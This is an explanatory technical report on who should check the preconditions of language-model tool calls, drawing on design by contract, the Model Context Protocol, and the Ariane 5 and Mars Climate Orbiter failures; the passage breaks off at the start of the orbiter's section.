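# Precondition checking when language models call tools

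## What a tool call is, and who should check its preconditions

On its own, a large language model can only produce text, so other software has to act on that text to look up a price, edit a file or draw a picture. This is usually done through tool calling. A tool is a piece of software, such as a database query, a file editor or an image generator, that a developer has made available to the model. A tool call is a structured request, written by the model, that names a tool and gives its arguments. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, runs the model, passes its calls to the tools and returns the results to it. The tool boundary is the point where a call leaves the orchestrator and enters the tool.

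A tool works only if certain conditions, called preconditions, hold when it is called. For example, a file must exist before a tool can read it, and an order must exist before a tool can refund it. Programmers have argued for more than thirty years about whether the calling code or the called code should check preconditions. They are arguing about it again because language models now often write the calls, and nobody can predict what a model will write by reading its source code. If nothing stops an invalid call, it may crash, which draws attention, or it may return a normal-looking result that the model then relies on in its next steps.

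### One call from description to result

Suppose a developer offers a model an invented tool, `generate_image`, which draws a picture from a text prompt in the style of an existing picture. It takes a width, a height, a prompt and the identifier of the reference image. The developer first has to describe it. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of an open standard for connecting models to tools, a definition holds a name, a description in plain language and an input schema, which declares the fields of a valid call with their types and ranges:

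```json
{
  "name": "generate_image",
  "description": "Draws a picture from a prompt, in the style of a reference image. Width and height are in pixels.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "width":  { "type": "integer", "minimum": 256, "maximum": 2048 },
      "height": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 256, "maximum": 2048 },
      "prompt": { "type": "string" },
      "reference_image": { "type": "string" }
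    },
    "required": ["width", "height", "prompt", "reference_image"]
  }
}
```

The orchestrator sends this definition to the model as text, together with the user's request. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that the company's servers insert such definitions into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input, in a syntax the model has been trained on. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never sees the tool's code, only the schema and, later, the results. If `generate_image` fails on pictures wider than 1,500 pixels and the developer left that out of the definition, nothing in the model's input indicates the limit.

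The model then writes its call:

```json
{
  "name": "generate_image",
  "arguments": {
    "width": 1024,
    "height": 768,
    "prompt": "a lighthouse at dusk",
    "reference_image": "img_7f3a"
  }
}
```

Unless constrained, a model generates a tool call like any other text, and it may misspell a field or put a word where a number belongs. Providers can rule out such errors with constrained decoding, in which the software that runs the model permits only those next pieces of text that keep the output within a declared grammar. OpenAI's version, called strict mode, makes calls reliably follow the schema, whereas the company otherwise promises only best effort. To use strict mode, the developer must mark every field as required and forbid extra ones, and some features of the schema language do not work. If the developer omits the setting in OpenAI's newer interface, the servers use strict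 mode when they can convert the schema and best effort when they cannot, and the response shows which was used.

The call now reaches the orchestrator as data. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows it as a block with an identifier, the tool's name and the arguments. In OpenAI's interface, the arguments arrive as a string that the developer's code has to parse. At this point the developer can add any test, or none. OpenAI's demonstration, which has none, offers a horoscope tool whose single argument is a string described as "An astrological sign like Taurus or Aquarius". The sample code parses the arguments and passes the sign to a function, which puts it in front of the words "Next Tuesday you will befriend a baby otter." A call with the sign "dishwasher" would satisfy the schema even in strict mode, run without an error and return a horoscope. This does no harm in a demonstration, but it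 is an example of a silent failure, in which a call misses its purpose and still returns a normal-looking result.

Execution comes next, and who runs the tool varies. According to Anthropic, the developer's application most often runs it. Anthropic's servers run a few tools, such as web search, and have usually finished before the application sees anything, so an orchestrator has no chance to intervene. Under the Model Context Protocol, the orchestrator sends the call to a separate server, whose author the developer may not know.

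The tool's output goes back to the model with the identifier of the call that produced it. The model then writes an answer or another call, and the loop repeats until the model makes no more calls. A failed call can come back with an error flag. The Model Context Protocol separates protocol errors, such as an unknown tool, which models can seldom fix, from tool execution errors, such as a value out of range. Orchestrators should pass execution errors to the model so it can correct the arguments and retry. The 2026 specification classes failed input validation as an execution error. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal for changing the protocol, had recommended this because tasks were failing that a model could have saved if it had received the reason for the error. According to Anthropic, its model Claude will retry an invalid request two or three times before apologising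 to the user. This error handling works only if the tool reports the failure. If `generate_image` returns a picture and no error flag, the loop continues as if the call had succeeded.

### Preconditions, postconditions and the Hoare triple

The computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare gave the idea of a precondition its exact form in 1969. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wanted to prove properties of programs by deduction, as geometers prove theorems, and needed a way to tie a program to the circumstances in which its results are valid. He wrote P {Q} R for the claim that if the assertion P is true before program Q starts, the assertion R is true when it finishes. Later authors moved the braces and changed the letters, and the modern form is

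{P} C {Q}

where P is the precondition, C is the command or component, and Q is the postcondition: what the component promises to be true afterwards, if the precondition held. *FM-Agent* (2026), which applies the method to large systems with the help of language models, has a one-line example: {x > 0} y := x + 1 {y > 1}. For a whole function, *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) takes a routine that finds the largest number in a list. Its precondition is that the list is not empty. Its postcondition is that the returned number belongs to the list and that no number in the list exceeds it. Together the two make up the routine's contract.

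The triple {P} C {Q} means that if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, Q is true afterwards. It implies nothing about cases where P is false, so if somebody calls the routine on an empty list, it may crash or return zero and the triple is still true. Hoare also counted facts about the machine among the preconditions. Computers differ in what they do when a sum exceeds the largest number they can hold, and he wrote that a programmer who relies on one such behaviour should state it explicitly, so that others can see where the program will still work. An undeclared limit in reused software destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

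Triples can also form chains. By Hoare's rule of composition, if {P} A {R} and {R} B {Q} both hold, then {P} A; B {Q} holds. The middle assertion R is both the postcondition of A and the precondition of B, so programmers can verify each function separately and still trust the whole. If A is the model and B is the image tool, R is the precondition of `generate_image`, and somebody has to establish that the model's output satisfies it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of open-source agents, explains why this step fails. Conventional callers can rely on a unit's specification without checking it again because the unit's code fixes its behaviour. A model's behaviour varies between runs, and its input can steer it, so its postcondition "never holds by construction" and holds only where the program checks it. A test between the model and the tool repairs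 the chain, because the model and test together have a postcondition that follows from code: either R holds, as far as the test can determine, or the call goes no further.

Authors differ on what a precondition may refer to. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* treats it as a statement about the function's input alone. That is too narrow for `generate_image`, which may receive a valid identifier for a picture that has been deleted. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) defines a tool's precondition over both the input i and the current state s, as Pre(i, s), and shows how to add one to an existing tool without changing its code. The new tool takes the same input as the old one, but it may change the state from s to s′ only if Pre(i, s) is true and the old tool allowed that change. In the paper's example travel contract, a booking requires a recorded hotel rating of at least 7, and a rating still under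 assessment does not count.

### Five kinds of precondition and five places for a check

The schema of `generate_image` covers only a small part of what has to be true for a call to be valid. The preconditions fall into five kinds, in a sorting that is the report's own:

| Kind | In the image tool | What a test has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Form | All four fields are present; width and height are whole numbers from 256 to 2048 | The call |
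| Meaning of values | The numbers count pixels; the prompt describes a picture | The call, and what its writer meant by the values |
| Current state | The reference image still exists; the account has credit left | The image store and the account, at the time of the call |
| Earlier steps and permission | The upload of the reference image has finished; this user may use it | A record of past steps and of rights |
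| The user's intent | The user wanted this picture, in this shape and this style | What the user has written, or the user's answer to a question |

A schema check tests whether a call has the declared fields, types and ranges, regardless of what the values mean. Of the kinds of precondition in the table, it therefore covers only form. The other kinds can overlap. For example, a permission that an administrator can withdraw at any time also depends on current state.

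The reference-image identifier alone has preconditions of every kind: it must be a string, it must name an image rather than a shopping basket, the image must still exist, the user must have a right to it, and it must be the picture the user had in mind. In the Model Context Protocol, such an identifier is a handle. The current version of the protocol keeps no session between calls, so a server that needs to remember something issues a handle and has the model pass it back as an argument (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The handle is an ordinary string, which the model has to copy correctly. Under the specification's guidance, a server that can identify its callers should check the caller's authorisation on every call and not treat possession of a handle as proof of it. The tool's description should also state how long handles last, and a call with an expired handle should return an error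 that gives the cause.

A check on any of these conditions can live in five places:

1. The prompt. The developer writes the condition into the instructions or the tool description and relies on the model to observe it.
2. Constrained decoding. The software that generates the model's output excludes calls of the wrong form.
3. The orchestrator. Ordinary code examines the call before passing it on. It can consult the conversation, the user's identity and a log of earlier calls, and it can put a question to the user.
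4. The tool. Code on the far side of the tool boundary examines the arguments and whatever state it can read.
5. The system behind the tool. The image store, the database or the operating system refuses the operation.

A line in the prompt is a request and doesn't check anything, so Weng and colleagues rank it lowest among their levels of assurance. Some conditions need no check because a designer can make them impossible to violate. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already has. If the user has just picked an order from a menu, the refund tool should take no parameters and the program should supply the order number. OpenAI also warns against a light switch tool with separate yes-or-no fields for on and off, since a call can set both to true. Similarly, an orchestrator that has just received the user's upload can fill in `reference_image` itself,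 so the model can't copy it wrongly.

### Meyer's rule: one condition, one responsible side

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, thought it was a mistake to test the same condition in every possible place. *Applying “Design by Contract”* (Meyer, 1992) describes software as a set of components bound by contracts, using a Paris courier as an example. The client supplies a package of at most 5 kilograms, no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and pays 100 francs. The courier delivers it within four hours. The weight limit is an obligation for the client and a benefit for the courier, who need not deal with heavier parcels. In software, the client is the component that makes a call, and the supplier is the component that answers it. *Building bug-free O-O software*, Eiffel Software's introduction to the method, explains that the client must ensure the precondition and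 the supplier may assume it. A violated precondition is therefore always a bug in the client, and a violated postcondition is always a bug in the supplier.

From this Meyer derived what he called an absolute rule, that a condition may appear in a routine's precondition or be tested in its body, "but never in both". He thought redundant checks do harm, because each one is more software that can go wrong at run time and so calls for further checks, without end. He was arguing against defensive programming, the textbook advice to protect every module with as many checks as possible, including those its callers have already made, in the belief that a redundant check is at worst useless. He considered complexity the worst single obstacle to software quality, and in many existing programs he could hardly find the "islands of useful processing in oceans of error-checking code".

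In *Design by Contract*, a 1991 book chapter that makes the argument at greater length, Meyer grants that designers who check twice have an understandable motive, since checking twice is better than not checking at all. The 1992 article goes further and allows that defensive programming may be the only reasonable approach where programmers have no written assertions. The rule against double checking is therefore meant for people who have put their contracts in writing. A developer whose tool description is one vague sentence has not done this and cannot invoke the rule.

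Meyer offered no absolute rule for whether a routine or its clients should be responsible for the condition. A "demanding" routine has a strong precondition and leaves the work to its clients, while a "tolerant" one has a weak precondition and handles odd cases itself. He advised choosing whichever keeps the whole architecture simplest, and his experience with Eiffel's libraries had inclined him towards the demanding style. A demanding `generate_image` accepts only the sizes it can draw, whereas a tolerant one might accept any size and scale it to the nearest one it can draw. The scaling doesn't breach the contract as long as the contract specifies it.

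Critics objected that demanding routines force every client to repeat the same test. Meyer replied that a client can guarantee a condition without testing for it. A program that has just put an element into a queue can remove one without checking whether the queue is empty, because the postcondition of the first operation implies the precondition of the second. Where clients do have to test, he decided who should be responsible by looking at how they handle a failure. If they all do the same thing, the contract is too demanding and the supplier should handle the failure itself. If each does something different, the test belongs with the clients, because a general-purpose supplier such as a queue module lacks the context to choose a response. Similarly, an image tool that receives the identifier of a deleted picture can refuse the call, but the choice between a new upload, another picture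 and no reference depends on a conversation the tool can't access.

Eiffel Software, in documentation from 2001, requires contracts to be in good faith, meaning that everything in a precondition must be available to the clients that must satisfy it. If a routine requires n to be greater than zero but n is a hidden variable, an honest client has no way to comply. A tool's author can easily break this rule when the client is a model. If `generate_image` requires credit in the account but no tool reports the balance, the model cannot check whether the condition is met.

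The theory also defines failure. A routine that doesn't fulfil its contract has failed and must raise an exception in its caller, which can try another way or report failure to its own caller. Meyer found an Ada textbook whose square-root routine, given a negative number, printed a message and then returned to its caller as if it had succeeded. He observed that a typical use for square roots in Ada was computing the paths of missiles. Eiffel Software calls returning in a seemingly normal state after missing the contract "the worst possible way to handle an exception". Hoare's rule of composition explains why this is so serious. The caller continues on a false assertion, with nothing in its data to show that it is false, and every later step that depends on that assertion also loses its guarantee.

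Meyer's rule forbids programmers to write the precondition test into the routine's body, but it allows the system to run the test automatically. By default, code compiled with an Eiffel compiler evaluates every precondition on entry to a routine. For a finished product, Eiffel Software recommends turning assertion monitoring off or limiting it to preconditions, depending on speed, how serious mistakes would be, and how much the developers trust their work. Turning it off is justified because assertions always hold in a system without bugs, so monitoring them makes no difference to what the program does.

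### Between the check and the use

All this presupposes that a condition stays true once a client has tested it. Meyer saw that it may not, and used a queue of limited capacity to show why:

```
if not q.full then
    q.put (x)
end
```

In a sequential program, the insertion is bound to succeed. But if several processors share the queue, as Meyer pointed out, another client can fill it between the test and the insertion, making the call invalid even though the test result was correct. He concluded that preconditions may need a different interpretation in parallel computation, and left the question to work then under way. Eiffel Software describes the same problem in ordinary file handling. A routine requires a readable file and the client checks that it is readable, but in rare cases a user or another program changes the file before the routine reads it. Eiffel Software's remedy is to catch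 the resulting exception and retry up to a fixed number of times.

When a model calls tools, a long time can pass between checking a precondition and making the call. A conventional client tests a queue just before using it. A model may learn from one result that `img_7f3a` exists but call `generate_image` many steps later, or after a long wait for the user to approve the cost. By then the server may have deleted the picture. The Model Context Protocol specification gives the example of a shopping basket that expires after 24 hours of inactivity. The contract can also change. In one of the specification's samples, the list of tools has a lifetime of five minutes. If a server swaps in a new `generate_image` with a limit of 1,024 pixels during that time, it may receive calls that follow the old terms. Meyer's rule forbids such substitutions, since a replacement may not demand more than the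 original routine or deliver less.

A precondition check is reliable only if nothing can change the state between the check and the action, and usually only the component that owns the state can ensure that. For example, an image store can look up and read an image in one atomic operation, or report that the image doesn't exist. An earlier check in the orchestrator is still useful because it catches most mistakes before they do any harm, but it can't guarantee that the precondition will still hold when the tool runs. In Meyer's terms, a tool has to be tolerant about state that others can change. Its contract then treats "no such image" as a possible outcome rather than a bug in the client.

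### A model in the client's place

Eiffel Software says that contracts govern only relations between two software modules, not those between a module and a person or an external device. A program should catch erroneous user input with ordinary tests rather than contracts. A model that writes a tool call is software and acts as the client, but its output has a lot in common with something a person typed.

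In Eiffel, a programmer fixes a bug in the client by finding and repairing the faulty line, and from then on that call is correct. A model has no such line to repair. The developer can reword the tool description or change to another model, and either may make the violation rarer, but neither guarantees that the assertion always holds, which was the justification for switching the monitoring off. The model's input may also contain web pages and messages from strangers, so a call can carry out a third party's wishes. On this view a tool call is outside input, and the Model Context Protocol treats it that way by requiring servers to validate all tool inputs. An orchestrator must also treat a tool's annotations, which describe how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

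A model nevertheless differs from a person at a keyboard or a temperature sensor, because its input includes the tool's contract. Anthropic describes tool use as a contract between the application and the model, much like any other typed interface, except that the caller is a language model choosing on the basis of a conversation. The wording of the contract affects what the model does. Anthropic attributes invalid calls mostly to tool definitions that contain too little information, and recommends more detailed descriptions. A model can also respond to an error message by sending a corrected call. Anthropic is describing its own product and gives no figures, but other developers also return errors to the model so that it can correct its calls. A developer who treated tool calls only as outside input would have little reason to explain the preconditions to the model, and would miss an easy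 way to prevent violations.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different decisions. The model's resemblance to a client is a good reason to write preconditions where the model will read them, including those that no schema can express, and to give it tools to look up those that depend on state. But the resemblance doesn't justify assuming that the preconditions hold, so ordinary code still has to test them. This test doesn't break Meyer's rule against redundancy, because stating a precondition in the model's input does not check it.

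The orchestrator and the tool are both conventional software, so Meyer's question applies to them in its original form. By Eiffel's principles, the orchestrator should test outside input when it arrives and then act as a client, responsible for meeting the tool's precondition. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built this way. Each tool t has a contract {P} t {Q}, and the orchestrator keeps a typed record of the facts it has verified so far. When the model needs a tool, the orchestrator ranks the candidates, removes those whose preconditions are false in the record, rescales the probabilities of the rest and draws one of them. It adds the tool's result to the record only if the postcondition holds, and otherwise discards it. The precondition check does not use anything the model has written about the state of the world. The design's weakness is that the record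 changes only when a verified result comes back. If another program deletes a picture, the picture stays in the record, so a precondition can pass the check and still be false when the tool runs.

The author of a tool has a further reason to test preconditions. Meyer's argument assumes that the parties are honest and the contract is fully spelled out. But a tool on a public server receives calls from orchestrators written by strangers, and some of those orchestrators may test nothing. If the tool leaves a condition to those clients, nobody checks it, which is the one outcome defensive programmers were right to fear. The two sides can also test different things. The orchestrator can read the conversation to test for permission, while the tool can read the image store to test whether an image exists. Meyer's complaint still fully applies where both test the same thing. If both contain the number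 2,048, somebody will eventually change it in only one of them.

Neither program can settle whether a call matches the user's intent. Suppose the user has uploaded two photographs and the model passes the identifier of the wrong one. The call has the right form, the picture exists, and the user owns it, so both programs will accept it. Only the user can evaluate this condition, so the Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that orchestrators display the inputs before sending them. Eiffel's rule of good faith applies to that display as well, because a user who sees the string `img_7f3a` without the photograph can't tell that it is the wrong one.

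## Ariane 5 Flight 501: an undeclared limit in reused software

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off its path about 37 seconds after engine ignition, broke up and exploded near its launch site in French Guiana. The French and European space agencies appointed an inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, which published its findings six weeks later in *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996). The guidance hardware was working, but software reused from Ariane 4 could handle one number only up to a certain limit. The specification did not mention this limit, and Ariane 5 exceeded it. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996), an analysis from the French research institute INRIA, puts the loss at about 370 million dollars and a year's delay.

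### From one conversion to the break-up

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference units. Each used gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer to work out where the rocket was pointing and how it was moving. One unit was active and the other ran in parallel as a backup. They sent their data over a shared bus to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the nozzles of the boosters and the main engine. The units and their software were practically the same as on Ariane 4.

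One of the values the software calculated was the horizontal bias, an indicator of how precisely the unit was aligned, which depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. The program held it as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format with room for enormous values, and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. As a Hoare triple, the conversion of a number x is

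{−32,768 ≤ x ≤ 32,767} n := integer(x) {n is x, as a whole number}

On Ariane 4, the flight path during the first 40 seconds kept the value inside this range with room to spare. Ariane 5 accelerates harder at the start and follows a different path, so its horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast, and the value passed the upper limit. From there to the break-up took a little over two seconds:

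| Time from the ignition command | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 s | The units enter flight mode, in which their alignment software runs for 50 s |
| about 7 s | Lift-off |
| 36.7 s | The conversion fails in the backup unit, which shuts down |
| about 0.05 s later | The conversion fails in the active unit, which shuts down and transmits diagnostic data |
| immediately afterwards | The main computer reads the diagnostic data as flight data and swings the nozzles to their extreme position |
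| about 39 s | The rocket meets the air at more than 20 degrees, the boosters tear away, and the self-destruct system fires |

Lions's board considered this chain of events established beyond reasonable doubt. Searchers had recovered both units, whose memory still held the details of the error. Simulations using the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

The conversion that failed was doing nothing useful. It belonged to the software that aligns the unit before launch by finding the direction of gravity and of north. On Ariane 4, flight mode began nine seconds before the end of the countdown. If the controllers halted the countdown after that, realigning the unit would have taken 45 minutes or more, and they might have missed a short launch window. The engineers therefore let the alignment continue for 50 seconds after flight mode began, long enough for the ground equipment to take back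 control. This feature proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 does not need it because its launch preparation is different, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. The alignment would have switched off about ten seconds after the failure.

The alignment software also had the precondition that the rocket be standing in a known, fixed position. On Ariane 4, it ran for about 40 seconds of flight, when this condition was false, and treated the rocket's motion as sensor error. This did no harm because the results served no purpose after lift-off.

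### A limit missing from the specification

The engineers had analysed every operation that could raise an exception, an error signal that interrupts the program, and found seven variables that might cause one during a conversion. To meet their target of 80% for the computer's maximum workload, they protected only four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This reasoning was wrong for the horizontal bias, and Lions's board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against trajectory data.

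The project partners made the decision jointly, at several contractual levels. But the source code gave no reason for it, and among so many documents it was, in the board's words, "essentially obscured, though not deliberately" from outside reviewers. The unit's specification did not state the limit, and the partners had agreed to leave out the Ariane 5 trajectory data that would exceed it.

Tests could still have exposed the conflict. The supplier tested the unit rigorously against environmental stresses but did not run it through Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, because the specification didn't require it. This could have been done on the ground, with a turntable for the rotations and simulated signals for the accelerations. The project first planned to feed test signals to the real units in its simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software models of the units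 instead. It did so because it considered the units fully qualified already, and because the simulation facility worked in steps of 6 milliseconds while the units worked in steps of 1 millisecond. The board accepted these reasons as technically valid but saw a definite risk in assuming that use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit for a different rocket.

### Diagnostic data read as flight data

The failed conversion affected the nozzles only because of a second failure, at the boundary between the inertial unit and the main computer. When the active unit stopped, it transmitted a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. This was possible because almost any bit pattern of the right length can be read as a number. The main computer calculated a large deviation in attitude that had not occurred and moved the nozzles to correct it. The message had an acceptable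 form, but it violated a precondition about the meaning of its values. An orchestrator would make the same mistake if it passed one tool's error message to the next tool as if it were a result.

Le Lann traces this failure to an unstated assumption that a failed unit would send nothing, but the unit's specification required it to report its failure on the bus. Le Lann would have listed every kind of message that the main computer could receive and given that computer separate tasks for flying the rocket and handling error reports.

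Rejecting the diagnostic pattern would probably not have saved the flight. The main computer would still have had no attitude data, and the board considered the loss of the mission inevitable once the second unit stopped. Le Lann concedes that separate tasks would not have prevented this accident. He suggests that a main computer that could derive a correct value from several units' outputs could have compensated for the missing check inside them. This only works if enough units produce correct values, and neither unit on Flight 501 did.

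### Why the backup failed too

Both units on Ariane 5 ran identical software and sensed the same motion, so a value too large for one was too large for the other. Once the rocket produced such a value, the probability that both would fail was close to 1. The backup had stopped in the previous 72-millisecond data cycle, so the main computer had nothing to switch to when the active unit failed. Failures with separate causes, such as a broken component in one unit, are much less likely to coincide. If each unit independently has a one in a thousand chance of failing during a flight, the chance that both fail is one in a million.

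Adding more identical units would not have helped. Le Lann gives the usual formulas for a system that must survive f failed units. It needs at least f + 1 units if a failed unit falls silent, and more than 2f if a failed unit may send wrong values, so that the correct units can outvote the failed ones. A design fault common to all n units makes f equal to n, so no number of units is enough. He says designers must either prove that the design contains no such fault or use units of different designs.

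The same focus on random hardware failures shaped the response to an error. The processor detected the failed conversion. As its specification required for any exception, the unit then reported the failure on the bus, stored the details in memory and shut the processor down. Marin David Condic, a software engineer, reconstructed the reasoning in a newsgroup for the programming language Ada. On Ariane 4, a value so far outside the flight profile most likely meant a bad sensor, so the right reaction was to hand control to the other unit, whose sensor might still be good.

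The sensors on Ariane 5 were working, but the assumption about the flight profile was wrong. According to the board, the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". A unit cannot restart in flight because its attitude is too difficult to recalculate after a shutdown.

### Would a written precondition have exposed the fault?

The report soon became evidence for competing views of software engineering. Nuseibeh, in a column for the magazine *IEEE Software*, collected the interpretations then in circulation, beginning with the programmers, who called it a programming error. Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Meyer gave a different diagnosis in January 1997. They thought the engineers had every right to leave out a check on a condition that their analysis had ruled out, and the analysis was correct for Ariane 4. What they found unacceptable was reusing the module without a precise specification.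 The limit appeared in an obscure part of a mission document, they wrote, and nowhere in the code. In Eiffel it would have stood at the head of the routine:

```
require
    horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
```

"Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane" argues that a declared precondition would probably have prevented the crash, and gives three ways it could have helped. Assertions switched on during testing might have exposed the error. They could also have stayed on in flight, though the limits on the computer's workload meant that they probably would not have. The paper emphasizes the third way, documentation. It argues that the quality-assurance team would have systematically checked that every call satisfied every precondition, and would have seen at once that Ariane 5 did not meet the expectations of a routine written for Ariane 4.

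Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, replied at length. Ken Garlington had developed flight-control software for military aircraft since 1984, on projects that included linking inertial units to flight controls. For a review to have caught the fault, according to Garlington, five things all had to go right:

1. Someone had to write the precondition down, and correctly. The team had judged an overflow improbable and might have left it out.
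2. The reviewers needed the right expertise. The unit was consistent in itself and failed only as part of the larger rocket, for which another company was responsible.
3. They had to read the code. In Garlington's experience, senior system architects often prefer documents in English.
4. They had to pick out this assertion among a great many and analyse it. The requirements did not necessarily give the range of the horizontal bias, so a reviewer would have had to calculate it from the flight profile and possibly other factors.
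5. They needed Ariane 5's trajectory, which the partners had deliberately left out of the specification.

Garlington used the article's own example to show how easily the first step goes wrong. The proposed precondition sets no lower bound, so a value below −32,768 would satisfy it and still fail to convert. The right upper bound also depends on scaling, because programs often scale a measurement so that its expected range fills the 16 bits. His illustration scales a bias between −25 and 25 to the whole range of integers, so that 20, an invented maximum for Ariane 4, becomes 26,214. The limit on the bias is then 25, and a precondition with `Maximum_bias` set to 32,767 would catch almost nothing. He also objected that the routine starts from an integer, so the real conversion would have failed before the precondition was tested. That is true only of the version on the website of Meyer's company,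 which wrongly calls the source value a 64-bit integer. The printed article calls it a 64-bit floating-point number, as the board did.

Garlington also doubted that the assertion would have exposed the fault in testing. It would have held on Ariane 4 flight data, and the main contractor had decided not to run the real units in its simulations of the flight. Enabling assertions for tests and disabling them for flight is also risky, because the program that flies then differs in timing and machine code from the one that passed the tests. He had documented Ada compilers that produced correct code with exceptions enabled but incorrect code with them suppressed. He also argued that contracts were unnecessary, because a test of the integrated system would very probably have caught the fault without any change to the code.

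The last of the five conditions is the hardest to get around, because nobody can tell whether a value will stay below a limit without knowing the flight that produces it. But the board's findings partly support Jézéquel and Meyer. The board noted that the unit's specification did not state the restrictions that came from its implementation. It wrote that declaring such limits should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and that a declaration would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. This favours declaring the limit in the specification rather than in the source code, because the people who knew the trajectory were more likely to read the specification.

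Jézéquel and Meyer later made more modest claims. In a 1997 newsgroup post that Garlington quotes, Jézéquel wrote that people can design by contract in any language. He was confident that simple assertions could have expressed the fatal assumption, but called it an open question whether they would be expressive enough for a full-sized mission-critical system. Meyer wrote in 2000 that the article had not meant that using Eiffel alone would have avoided the bug.

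Peter Ladkin (1998) called Jézéquel and Meyer's argument "fundamentally mistaken" and Garlington's critique broadly correct, but defended a conclusion closer to Jézéquel and Meyer's. He roughly divided faults into those of requirements, design and hardware. Everyone agreed that the hardware was sound, and Jézéquel and Meyer had themselves ruled out the design, so by his division they should have blamed the requirements. Instead they proposed a design remedy, notes on individual modules. Ladkin thought the fault did lie in the requirements, because the programmers had written the code to Ariane 4's requirements and nobody had carried the range limit over into Ariane 5's. The obvious repair is a better requirements process, for instance one that tests the integrated system. Le Lann reached a similar view by imagining the conversion done by a chip instead of a program. The rocket would have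 failed in the same way, and the board would have had to call it a hardware design error.

Ladkin also thought Garlington had attacked a straw man, since Jézéquel and Meyer never said that only their method could have caught the fault. He agreed with them that documenting assumptions about data ranges is good practice. He wanted a language that forces programmers to write "no handler" wherever they leave errors unhandled, so that safety examiners would see it, though he admitted that examiners might still skim over it. The Ariane engineers had left the variable unprotected on purpose and with their partners' agreement, so such a marker would have recorded a decision already made. It would have helped mainly if the engineers had also written down their reason, which was that leaving the variable unprotected was safe on Ariane 4's trajectory.

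### What a run-time check would have changed

If the programmers had written a correct precondition and left monitoring on in flight, the check would have found the value too large at 36.7 seconds and raised an exception. The specification prescribed a shutdown for any exception, so both units would still have shut down. In effect, the flight already had a run-time check. The board calls the exception an Operand Error, which according to KK6GM, a contributor to an Ada newsgroup, is apparently the floating-point chip's own signal for a number that does not fit into the integer. Jézéquel and Meyer wrote that no handler caught the exception and that it crashed the onboard computers. By the board's account, however, the units followed a specified procedure, and the main computer kept running and steering.

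A check with a different response could have worked. For example, a program can clamp a value that is too large, replacing it with the largest one that fits, and carry on. Condic suggested in 1997 that such arithmetic might have saved the rocket. In a fragment of Ada that circulates as the unit's source code, reproduced by palm123 (2020) in *Bogues de logiciel et bogues de management*, the program clamps the vertical bias to the 16-bit limits but converts the horizontal bias without clamping it. The fragment may not be genuine, because a post that KK6GM quotes dismisses the circulating code as a fabrication with syntax errors.

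A clamped horizontal bias would have been wrong but, by the board's account, harmless, because the alignment no longer served a purpose. In Le Lann's account it might not have been harmless, because the horizontal bias went to the main computer and determined the nozzle commands. The board describes no such link and attributes the nozzle movement to the diagnostic pattern. The software could also have stopped only the alignment task and kept the attitude calculation running.

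Either response requires someone to decide beforehand what the program should do when the condition is false. Garlington found this decision missing from the case for run-time assertions. In his experience, it is very difficult to make for a real-time system that can neither shut down nor turn to a human operator. The choice is usually easier for an orchestrator, which can refuse a tool call and ask the user, but its developer still has to write that response. If the orchestrator ends the task whenever a call is rejected, a check that is too strict or out of date will stop work that was going well.

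### The board's recommendations

The first recommendation from Lions's board, which required no check, was to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run only necessary software in flight.

In recommendation R4, the board called for a qualification review of every item of equipment that contains software, at which the project must state all restrictions on the equipment's use. In R5, it added that reviewers should identify the flight software's implicit assumptions about the values it receives and compare them with those restrictions. This comes close to checking each call against a precondition, as Jézéquel and Meyer wanted, though the board did not ask for any particular language or notation.

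R3 changes the response to an error by forbidding any sensor to stop sending "best effort data". Under this rule, a unit that meets an exception continues to supply its best estimate of the attitude. Garlington noted that these estimates could hide the random hardware faults that the original design was meant to catch. An estimate that looks like a measurement can cause a silent failure, so the receiving program needs a way to tell the two apart, whereas the main computer on Flight 501 could not distinguish even a diagnostic pattern from a measurement.

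Under R10, specifications and test requirements should include trajectory data. Without it, a reviewer who reads that the horizontal bias must stay below a certain value cannot tell whether it will, and the supplier can simulate only Ariane 4's trajectory.

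## Mars Climate Orbiter: correctly formatted numbers in the wrong unit

On 23 September 1999, NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, fired its main engine to enter orbit around Mars. Its signal disappeared 49 seconds earlier than predicted and never came back. A program on the ground had reported the force of the orbiter's thrusters in pounds, and the program that calculated its path read the numbers as newtons. Unlike the Ariane 5 specification, which left out the relevant limit, the orbiter's written specification named the right unit. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the programmers did not follow the specification, and no test or review caught the mistake in time.

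### The path of one thruster firing

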